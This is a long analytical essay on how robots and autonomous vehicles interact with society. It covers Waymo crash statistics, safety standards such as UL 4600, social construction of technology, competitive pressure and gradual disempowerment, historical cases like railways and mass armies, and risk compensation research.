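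Such a search can keep an unsafe machine off the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found dangerous situations in which nobody had known the system would fail. When a system crashes this often, how pedestrians' habits might change over a decade is not the main concern.

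A situation can also become hazardous because people change their behavior, for instance if pedestrians learn to step out closer to cars. Under ISO 21448, companies must plan how they will monitor their cars after release to find new hazards of this kind.

UL 4600, a standard whose drafting Koopman led, goes further. A company that follows it writes a safety case, a set of claims about why its cars are safe, with the argument and evidence for each. It also attaches measurements to the claims, with limits that show when a claim no longer holds. For example, a company might claim that pedestrians step out in front of its cars in no more than 2 percent of encounters. If its cars then recorded 3 percent, the company would know that the claim had failed, even if nobody had been hit. This directly answers the argument about changing settings, because the company checks every day whether the setting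 has changed instead of assuming that it stays fixed.

The weakness is that companies choose their own claims, and a company that never wrote down how often it expects pedestrians to step out has no figure to check against what happens. Outside experts can look for such gaps if they can see the safety case. According to Issues in Science and Technology, California has proposed requiring a safety case, while New York City requires companies testing driverless cars to certify that they follow best practice, with little further proof.

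### The robotaxi crash record

The best evidence for the engineers' method is Waymo's crash record. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025. It appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a republished company post. All four authors work for Waymo, but their crash data come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA and that other researchers can check.

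For their benchmark, Scanlon and colleagues combined crash and traffic records from 2023 for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They then adjusted for where and when Waymo's cars drive. This matters because robotaxis do much of their work late at night in dense areas, where people crash more. Human drivers who drove in the same places at the same times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of human drivers overall. Against that benchmark, the results were:

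| Type of crash | Reduction with Waymo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The confidence intervals account for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own.

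Researchers outside Waymo have found that its cars have a smaller advantage over human drivers in a broader class of crashes. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, read the crash reports one by one and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

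*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. The reduction was still 90 percent against the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, so the difference isn't mainly due to comparing Waymo's new cars with older ones.

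Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions than in crashes at intersections or with pedestrians. In figures up to June 2026, Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. For front-to-rear collisions, it reports 88 instead of 169. A robot car can avoid running into the car ahead, but it has less control over the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into the back of them only 40 percent less often. Even so, cautious robot braking does not seem to have caused more rear-end collisions overall.

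The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's own figure after 271.3 million miles is 82 percent. The advantage would probably have shrunk if people were learning to behave more dangerously around Waymo's cars. But better software could have offset such a change, and a running total is slow to show a recent decline.

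Public data don't show whether other companies do as well, because US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### What crashes per mile leave out

All these comparisons have the same form:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles).

The first fraction includes only crashes involving one of Waymo's cars. Waymo's published comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes much indirect harm. If a Waymo stops in a bike lane and a human driver hits a cyclist who swerves around it, the crash does not count against Waymo. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists blocked bike lanes among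 the dangers that crash studies miss.

People who never meet a robotaxi can appear only in the second fraction. If robotaxis led pedestrians to take more chances with every car, as on the invented street, the human crash rate would rise and Waymo would look safer by comparison. Waymo currently has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. If the benchmark rose by 10 percent, the reported reduction would rise from 82 to 84 percent. Scanlon and colleagues avoid this by using human crashes from 2023, but their results therefore exclude any later rise.

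Even a small effect on human drivers would matter, because people drove about 222 billion miles in the places and years that IIHS studied, more than 4,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars. If robotaxis had raised the human crash rate by just 0.015 percent, the extra crashes would have cancelled out all those Waymo avoided. An equally small fall would have doubled the benefit. No study could detect a change that small among the many other causes of crashes. With so few robotaxis, there may have been no effect at all.

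Engineers can fairly reply that they never claimed to measure how deployment changes society. The evidence is strong that, under present conditions, a mile in one of Waymo's cars is safer than a mile with a human driver.

### Drift towards the edge

The main criticism of correcting later is that organisations become less careful while nothing is going wrong. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving in a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards accidents.

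People notice costs and workload every day, but they usually can't see how close an accident is. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because someone who skips one check sees no harm as long as another check catches the mistake. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. People in different parts of the business had made decisions that seemed reasonable for their own work, but none could see how the decisions would combine.

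A robotaxi company could drift in the same way. It saves money each time it adds cars without adding remote staff, and on an ordinary day the staff still cope. Waymo's staff could not cope during the San Francisco power cut, although there is no public evidence that cost pressure was the reason. Drift also threatens the engineers' method, because monitoring costs money and seems least necessary when the record is good.

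Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares Rasmussen's view that organisations tend to migrate towards higher risk, but argues that they can detect this migration. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she proposes that engineers write down the assumptions a system's safety depends on, and decide how to check each one and what to do if it fails. A leading indicator is a measurement that gives warning before an accident. For a robotaxi fleet, one could be how long a car waits for remote help in the busiest hour of the month. For Tesla's supervised driving system, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends tracking near misses and how often the human driver has to step in.

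Waymo's record shows why crashes alone give too little warning. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries in 271.3 million miles. If the rate doubled, the company would expect two such crashes in the next 90 million miles instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Near misses are far more common, so a change in their rate would show up much sooner.

Leading indicators can therefore detect drift, and they could also detect societal feedback if someone measures how people behave. They are harder to interpret than crashes. More near misses might mean pedestrians are in greater danger, or only that they have learned how late a robot can brake. The company also owns the sensors and is under the same cost pressure that causes drift, so a regulator would need access to the data. American regulators do not yet have the data they would need. IIHS president David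 Harkey says the present data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously, and Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash reports by hand, as they did, will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

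## The case that society shapes robots and adapts to them

Engineers who monitor a robot after its release treat the people around it as a condition that might change, but many sociologists of technology argue that users, companies and lawmakers decide what a robot becomes. They therefore reject the idea that a robot arrives from outside as a finished machine and changes society. A related view is that robots spread slowly, and that law, insurance and habit usually catch up. Someone who held both views would see the Chicago petition against delivery robots as an ordinary stage in a technology's development and expect it to lead to better robots or clearer rules.

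### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the history of the bicycle to set out what sociologists now call the social construction of technology. A common bicycle of the 1870s had a very high front wheel. Athletic young men rode it, but women and elderly men saw it as dangerous, according to Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that different groups see the same machine differently and so want different things from its makers. The groups that matter can include people who don't use the machine. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* counts "anti-cyclists" among them, and by the same reasoning the Chicago petitioners are helping to decide what a delivery robot will be.

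When a machine causes a problem, people can change the machine, the law or their own attitudes. Pinch and Bijker give the example of a conflict over whether women on high-wheeled bicycles should wear skirts or trousers. Manufacturers could lower the wheel, or people could stop objecting to trousers. Likewise, if a delivery robot blocks wheelchairs, its makers can build a narrower robot, or a council can keep it off narrow pavements.

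The arguments end in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups that count no longer see a problem, even if nobody has solved the original one. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes. Few people liked the tyre, and racing cyclists did not care about vibration, but it won them over because it was faster. By 1898, people took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker date the start of this process to 1879. An engineer who assessed bicycles that year would have studied different machines, and probably different riders, from those on the road in 1898.

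People do not always adopt the faster machine. On a recumbent bicycle, the rider leans back with the pedals in front. Ahmed (2014) points out that people recognised it as faster than the usual design, yet racing authorities banned it and it has remained uncommon.

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that this approach neglects power. It tends to treat the groups as equals who reach agreement, and does not explain why one group's view prevails. They also criticise the usual research method, in which the researcher asks a few participants which groups matter and builds a list from their answers, because the list can leave out people whom nobody consulted. A researcher who began with a robot company, its customers and city hall might never hear of the wheelchair users, and would then report that everyone was content with the robot.

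### What roboticists expected of society

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gathered related research in their 1985 collection, *The Social Shaping of Technology*. Its main idea is that designers make choices, often without noticing, and that other choices would have suited other people. *Robots in society, society in robots* (Šabanović, 2010) examines how roboticists think about such choices. Between 2005 and 2007, Šabanović spent time at research institutes in Japan and the United States and interviewed 40 robotics researchers across the two countries.

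She mostly heard that researchers develop a robot, look for a use for it, and hope that society will accept it. One researcher in Japan said that almost all companies there had the technologies for home robots, "just not applications". Some were also ready to change people's surroundings to suit the robot. A Toyota representative suggested putting electronic tags on doors at home, because a robot finds it hard to tell a toilet door from a refrigerator door.

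Some people she met thought differently. One researcher saw no reason to develop technology that society would not accept, and another expected users to find uses for robots that nobody could predict, as they had with the personal computer.

Šabanović proposes mutual shaping instead. Designers build their assumptions about people into a robot, people use it in ways the designers did not expect, and both the robot and people's habits change as a result. Researchers found that in homes that acquired a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, men and teenagers who had not cleaned before began to do so. The designers of GRACE, a robot that asked people at a conference to help it find someone in a pink hat, found that people preferred to approach it in groups rather than one at a time. Šabanović therefore recommends that designers study where a robot will work and involve its users before they build it.

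Her interviews are about 20 years old and record what researchers said, so they cannot show how much influence users really have. But she gives a good reason to care what researchers say. If the public comes to believe that technical change is inevitable, people will concentrate on adapting to robots instead of trying to influence them, and the belief will come true.

People also influence robots without being asked. In *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023) expect people to enforce their norms on robots, for instance by insisting that a delivery robot move along the pavement as a person would. Waymo is making its cars "more human", according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a blog post about a Wall Street Journal report. The blogger is baffled by this because the cars already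 crash less than human drivers do. A sociological explanation would be that a robotaxi has to satisfy passengers and other drivers as well as safety engineers.

### The argument from slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known recent case that societies have time to adjust, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They write about AI in general, but two of their main examples, electric factories and driverless cars, are physical. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and diffusion, the spread of those products among people and firms. Diffusion can require new workplaces, laws and norms, so it can go no faster than people and organisations change.

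For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electric power hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Safety has been the main limit on how fast driverless cars develop. Engineers improve a car by driving it, collecting data and using the data to make changes. A program that learns chess can repeat this loop millions of times in a few hours, because a lost game hurts nobody. A car company has to keep each round small until it knows that the last one was safe, and the process has taken over two decades. During that time, regulators and rival companies could learn from mistakes involving small fleets.

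Narayanan and Kapoor think that this learning has worked. Uber had to sell its driverless unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Waymo, the most cautious of the three, leads the market. They believe safety contributed to each outcome, and they give some of the credit to regulators, who mostly gathered evidence and set standards but could revoke a licence. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but a reckless operator did stop running its cars before it had a large fleet.

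Insurance could work the same way. If a company's robots injure more people, its insurer pays more claims and raises the premium, which gives the company a reason to fix the robots before legislators act.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes offered a middle view, which he called technological momentum. While a technology is young, people can decide fairly freely how to use it. As it matures, they build companies, skills and laws around it, so it becomes harder to redirect and increasingly shapes society.

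Electric factories fit this pattern. An owner who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor could have switched back. Once he had rebuilt the factory around a production line and trained his workers for it, switching back would have meant rebuilding it again.

On this view, robotaxis are still young in most cities. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways without disrupting much traffic, because people still had other ways to travel. Many factory robots belong to a mature system, since a car plant designed around robot arms cannot easily go back to welding by hand. The same kind of robot can be young in one place and mature in another. A hospital that has just bought a surgical robot can return it, but a hospital whose younger surgeons have only operated with one would first have to retrain them.

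Hughes's idea of momentum explains why riders seem so powerful in Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle, which was then young and fairly simple. But the idea is circular if the only evidence of momentum is that people have failed to change course. To avoid circularity, researchers would have to measure momentum separately, for example by estimating how long a city would need to replace its robotaxis with other transport. They would also have to explain exceptions such as nuclear power, which had huge plants and powerful supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash still held it back in many countries.

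### The setting still moves

Pinch and Bijker, MacKenzie and Wajcman, and Šabanović all reject the idea that robots change society on their own, but none of them needs to claim that society stays the same. A Roomba that draws teenagers into the cleaning has changed the household, whether the credit belongs to the robot or the family. Mutual shaping is about who or what directs the change, so it gives a safety assessor no reason to assume a fixed setting. If anything, it complicates the assessment, because the robot changes too.

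Klein and Kleinman complain that researchers who treat technology and society as a single web can no longer tell cause from effect. Their remedy is to stop the process at one moment and ask what is affecting what. For a safety assessment, that means changing one thing at a time. As before, let R(robot, setting) be the expected harm per encounter. Then

total change in harm = effect of the new setting + effect of the new robot,

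where

effect of the new setting = R(old robot, new setting) − R(old robot, old setting)

effect of the new robot = R(new robot, new setting) − R(old robot, new setting).

The original assessment is wrong by the size of the new setting's effect. Someone who trusts society to shape robots well expects the new robot to reduce harm by enough to offset that effect. This is possible, and Waymo's record is consistent with it. But the argument leaves out the harm that people do to one another.

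On the invented street with half robots and bolder pedestrians, human drivers hit 2 people per million encounters and robots hit 0.4. If regulators made the company halve its robots' collisions, the total would fall from 2.4 to 2.2, still more than the 2 before the robots came. Even if the robots never hit anyone, the total would only return to 2. To get below 2, the city would have to change something other than the robots. For example, a lower speed limit that halved the human drivers' collisions would bring the total down to 1.4, even if the robots still hit 0.4.

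The correction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is also weakest for this kind of harm. They explain that market pressure works better in transport than in social media, because people can usually trace a crash to a product, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. A pedestrian's new habit of stepping into the road is closer to the social media case, because when a human driver hits that pedestrian, the driver's insurer pays and the robotaxi company's premium doesn't change.

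### What adaptation costs and how long it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adaptation can be painful. They note that industrialisation brought rapid urban growth, harsh working conditions and inequality, and that carmakers in the early decades did not regard safety as their responsibility. Society adapted to the car, but the standards and expectations that people now take for granted took over a century to develop, and people died in the meantime.

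The length of the delay matters even if society eventually adapts perfectly. Suppose a city has 100 million encounters a year like those on the invented street. If robots raise the collision rate from 2 per million to 2.4, the city has 40 more collisions a year. An extra 40 people will have been hit if it lowers the speed limit after one year, and an extra 200 if it takes five years.

Society can also be slow to trust robots that are safe. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that public trust in Waymo has not kept up with its strong safety data, and that health care spent 30 years learning to deal with the gap between being safe and feeling safe. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, this distrust does the same harm as a regulator's delay.

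Whether society can adapt in time depends on how fast robots spread compared with how fast rules and habits change. Robots are still spreading slowly across the United States as a whole, where robotaxis do only a tiny share of the driving. But in a few cities Waymo's rides have multiplied within two years, while a safety standard can take most of a decade to revise. Pedestrians respond to the traffic on their own street, so a technology can be rare nationally and still spread too fast for one neighbourhood to adapt.

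Slow change can also go unnoticed. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. A similar caution applies to robots. If pedestrians step out slightly more often each year, no single year's increase will look alarming, and a city that kept no counts before the robots arrived will have no baseline for comparison.

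Defenders of adaptation can reasonably reply that robots will not make up half the traffic overnight, so a city can learn while the harm is still small, and a neighbourhood that fills up early can serve as a warning to others. They can add that people can act to bring adaptation about instead of waiting for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to gather evidence early and track how fast people adopt new uses of AI, and they admit that slow regulation is a problem even if diffusion does not speed up. Dana and colleagues suspect that every robot system will have unintended consequences that become fully clear only after its release, so they want designers to build in ways to collect complaints and correct the robot.

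These replies are strongest where somebody has the power to act and a reason to do so. Toronto's council could keep delivery robots off the pavements because few people in the city depended on them. A company that wants to limit its own fleet has less freedom to do so if a rival is ready to take its customers.

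## The case that competition drives the change and makes it hard to reverse

A delivery company can keep its human couriers while its rivals switch to cheaper robots, but only as long as its customers will pay more or its owners will accept less profit. After that, the company shrinks and robots carry a larger share of the city's parcels, even though the company's managers never decided to use them. If firms and states that adopt robots regularly outgrow those that don't, a society can end up with far more robots and quite different institutions without anyone choosing that result.

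### How competition selects a technology

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a qualified defence of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument, people can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes. Dafoe and the sociologists can therefore both be right. No country's survival depended on the shape of the bicycle, but a great power that refused to build railways in the late nineteenth century would have faced rivals that could move their armies much faster.

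An invented example shows how selection works. Firms with robots start with 10 percent of a city's deliveries, and each year their business grows 5 percent more than that of firms with couriers. No firm ever switches. After t years,

robot deliveries ÷ human deliveries = (10 ÷ 90) × 1.05^t.

Robots make half the deliveries after 45 years and 90 percent after 90 years. If their advantage is 20 percent a year, they reach 90 percent in 24 years. In practice some courier firms would copy their rivals, which would speed up the shift. But if customers came to prefer couriers, or the city taxed robots until their advantage disappeared, the share would stop rising. The argument therefore depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts, and both could differ greatly between a warehouse and a nursing home.

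Whether competitors can keep out a technology that gives an advantage depends partly on who makes the rules. Racing authorities could ban the faster recumbent bicycle because their rules bound every rider. No authority makes rules for every country, so a government that keeps robots out of its factories or its army has to consider what its rivals will do.

There is some evidence that such rivalry speeds up adoption. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It also found that governments' policies to promote new technology were related to their worries about growing competition. These findings support Dafoe's mechanism, but they don't show what kind of society results from faster adoption.

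### Structural risk

After a serious accident, investigators usually look for a fault in the machine or somebody who misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that they should also examine the incentives people were under. They call a risk structural if it would stay much the same even if one person had behaved better. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

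Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. They write that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that a brake that reacted too often would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the driverless unit. More careful engineers would have faced these pressures too.

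Competition made turning off the brake more tempting but not inevitable, since Waymo was more cautious in the same market. A regulator who tests only the car might find that the brake is off but would not learn why, and the same pressure could lead to a different shortcut in the next model.

Machines that work as designed can also create structural risk. Some historians think Europe's railways helped bring about the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so waiting was dangerous even for one that only wanted to defend itself. Historians still dispute how much this mattered.

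Armed robots could put governments in a similar position. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would probably turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". An adversary could hold the same view. Neither side can be sure what the other is building, so each has a reason to prepare, and its preparations confirm the other's fears. There is no legislature to change these incentives between countries. Within a country, legislators can do so through regulation and liability law, although regulators often lack the staff and expertise.

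### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the institutions that look after people's interests. They write about AI in general and mostly about mental work, but part of their argument depends on robots, because software alone can't harvest a crop or guard a border.

The argument starts from the fact that employers and rulers need people. Labour has received about 60 percent of America's gross domestic product for more than a century. Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, and even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the police and the army.

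People have bargaining power because governments and employers need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they relied on those citizens. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

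Robots could make employers and governments less dependent on people. A warehouse full of robots can keep sending out parcels during a strike, and a ruler with armed robots has less reason to worry that soldiers will refuse orders. If taxes on the profits from robots replaced taxes on wages, a government would also lose one of its reasons to keep people healthy and educated. Elections might continue, but a government could ignore voters with less risk.

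All of this could happen even if every robot were assessed as safe. The assessor of a warehouse robot asks whether it could crush a worker against a shelf, but has no reason to ask whether the workers could still win a strike. Her injury estimate might remain accurate for as long as the robot is in use. The loss of bargaining power would become societal feedback if it weakened the rules that keep robots safe, for instance because workers could no longer make employers follow them.

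Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could reinforce itself in several ways. If young people expect robots to take over welding, fewer of them will learn to weld, and employers who cannot find welders will buy robots. Employers also have a reason to prefer robots because they pay social security contributions only for people. Companies can spend some of their profits from the change on lobbying for laws that favour it. Even generous government support for people who lose their work to robots could backfire, because they would depend on the government while it depends less on them.

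Competition would also make the change hard to reverse. A country that wanted to go back would have to retrain its workers and pay higher costs while its rivals kept their robots. Kulveit and colleagues expect many restrictions to work only temporarily, because the more value a rule blocks, the more a company gains by evading it.

In the milder outcome in this argument, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the worst, people cannot meet their basic needs, and humanity might die out. The worst case requires machines to replace people in almost everything, including running the economy, so evidence about robots in warehouses has little bearing on it. Someone can accept that robots weaken workers' bargaining power without expecting extinction.

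*Gradual Disempowerment* is a conceptual argument, with historical examples but no statistical test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. The assumption matters because people who do the last tasks that robots cannot do may gain bargaining power until robots can do those too. For example, Waymo's cars waited for remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, and a strike by those staff could disrupt much more traffic than a strike by the same number of taxi drivers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything.

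### Railways and the mass army

Armies offer a test of part of the chain, because technology changed how many soldiers rulers needed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry the soldiers and their food. In the late twentieth century, guided missiles let a state strike from far away, which made a mass army less useful.

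The averages for years in which these countries were at war show when the change came:

| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and his co-authors then compared each country with itself over time, using 443 of these country-years. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, armies were on average about 2 million larger and took in an extra 2.1 percent of the population. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became effective, the share fell by about as much. The French Revolution, which many scholars consider the origin of the mass army, made no clear difference across the sample.

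In a more direct test, each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. Countries with longer railways were also more likely to have universal conscription, which did not let the rich buy their way out.

The evidence that railways made mass armies possible is strong, though not conclusive. States that wanted big armies might have built railways for them, but Onorato and colleagues report that governments expecting a war tended to take railways over and, with a few exceptions, did not build more. They also compare the British army, which railways could move and supply, with the navy, which had much less use for them. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 percent and the navy by just over 150 percent. This is what one would expect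 if railways mattered, but the army may also have grown because Britain had to hold a long line of trenches in the First World War.

The evidence is much weaker for missiles, the case that most resembles robots replacing soldiers. Countries with cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share of their people, but the link disappears if the two world wars are left out. Replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the analysis gives similar results, so the data can't separate the two. Onorato and colleagues also found no significant link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription.

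More importantly, they tested whether technology changed the size of armies, not whether large armies won people political rights. Democracies in their data mobilised a larger share of the population, by a little over 1 percentage point. That fits the idea that rulers gave the vote to people they needed as soldiers, but it fits equally well if people who already have the vote are more willing to fight.

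Railways also seem to have shifted power in more than one direction. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, a study of separatist movements in Europe, shows that railways could help a movement by connecting people within an ethnic region, or hinder it by extending the state's reach. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing it, and this warning applies to any history of the mass army told as a story of what trains did to politics.

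### States that live on oil

A government that gets most of its money from oil needs its citizens less as workers and taxpayers. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a preview of a state funded by profits from machines. They argue that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

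They give no data for this, and simply comparing oil states with other states would not settle the matter. Many oil states had authoritarian rulers before they had much oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. A better test would follow each country from before its first oil revenue and compare it with similar neighbours that found no oil.

Oil is also an imperfect comparison for robots because it lies under one country's territory, where the government can take over the wells. Robots and the companies that own them can move abroad, so a government that relied on taxing them might depend less on its citizens but more on a few firms.

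### Objections and replies

Laws can outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. People who have the vote can use it to protect that right, and courts and parties gain their own reasons to defend the system. A defender of the chain can reply that both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. These cases show that rights can survive when a government needs fewer soldiers, but they don't show what happens when it also needs fewer workers and taxpayers.

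States have also held back from using technologies that would have helped them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They add that such restraint may be temporary, and the United States did leave the missile treaty in 2002. For an agreement to work, countries must agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, and be able to check compliance and punish violations. Checking would be especially hard with armed robots. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but whether a drone needs a human to approve each shot can depend on its software.

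Competition can also reward caution, as Waymo's lead over its less careful rivals suggests. Customers who worry about crashes can choose a safer taxi, but choosing a different taxi doesn't protect anyone from gradually losing bargaining power.

Robots may also spread slowly enough for people to adapt. In the delivery example, a 5 percent advantage takes most of a century to transform the city, and its council could change the rules at any point. But fewer people may have the power to demand new rules near the end than at the start.

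### Evidence for and against

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track labour's share of national income and, separately, AI's share. For robots, comparing similar regions or industries that adopted them at different speeds would be more informative. The position would gain support if workers' share of income fell and their strikes failed more often where robots spread faster. It would lose support if robots took over most of an industry's tasks and the remaining workers kept their share and their influence. Higher wages early on would be weak evidence either way, because the simplified model also predicts them.

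The claim about governments would gain support if taxes on wages shrank before governments spent less on schools or made it harder to vote. It would lose support if governments that drew most of their revenue from automated industries kept spending more on schools and making it easier to vote, particularly if they had also replaced many of their soldiers and police with robots.

Attempts to reverse the change would provide the clearest evidence on whether competition makes that hard. So far, most places that have restricted robots, such as Toronto, did so before they had many. A better test would be a port or a parcel company that had relied on robots for a decade and then went back to human workers while its rivals did not. If several did so and kept their customers, competition would be a weaker force than supporters of this position assume.

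## Do people take more risks and travel more when machines are safer?

The four positions differ partly on how much people change their behaviour when a machine becomes safer, which researchers can measure. A robot's old assessment will stay roughly right if behaviour hardly changes, however fast competition spreads the robot, but if it changes a great deal, even careful monitoring may come too late. Economists and psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in cars with human drivers.

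Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity feel safer. Its size can be expressed as an offset:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ fall expected if nobody changes their behaviour).

The offset is the share of a safety gain that people cancel by changing their behavior. At 0 percent they behave as before, at 100 percent they cancel the whole gain, and above 100 percent the measure does more harm than good. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people aim for a fixed level of risk, which implies an offset of about 100 percent.

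### Peltzman on car safety rules

According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government in the 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the rules' effect from trends in road deaths, allowing for economic and other influences. He found some evidence that fewer drivers died but more pedestrians and cyclists did, leaving total deaths unchanged, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

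His explanation was that drivers trade safety against time. Drivers who are better protected in a crash risk less by hurrying, so they hurry more, and people outside the car bear part of the risk without any of the protection.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that other data contradicted Peltzman's theory of driver behavior. Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, and their deaths can rise simply because more people ride motorcycles. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for predictions, but he needed them to predict how many people would have died without the rules. According to Chicago Booth, Peltzman accepted some criticism of how he used the data.

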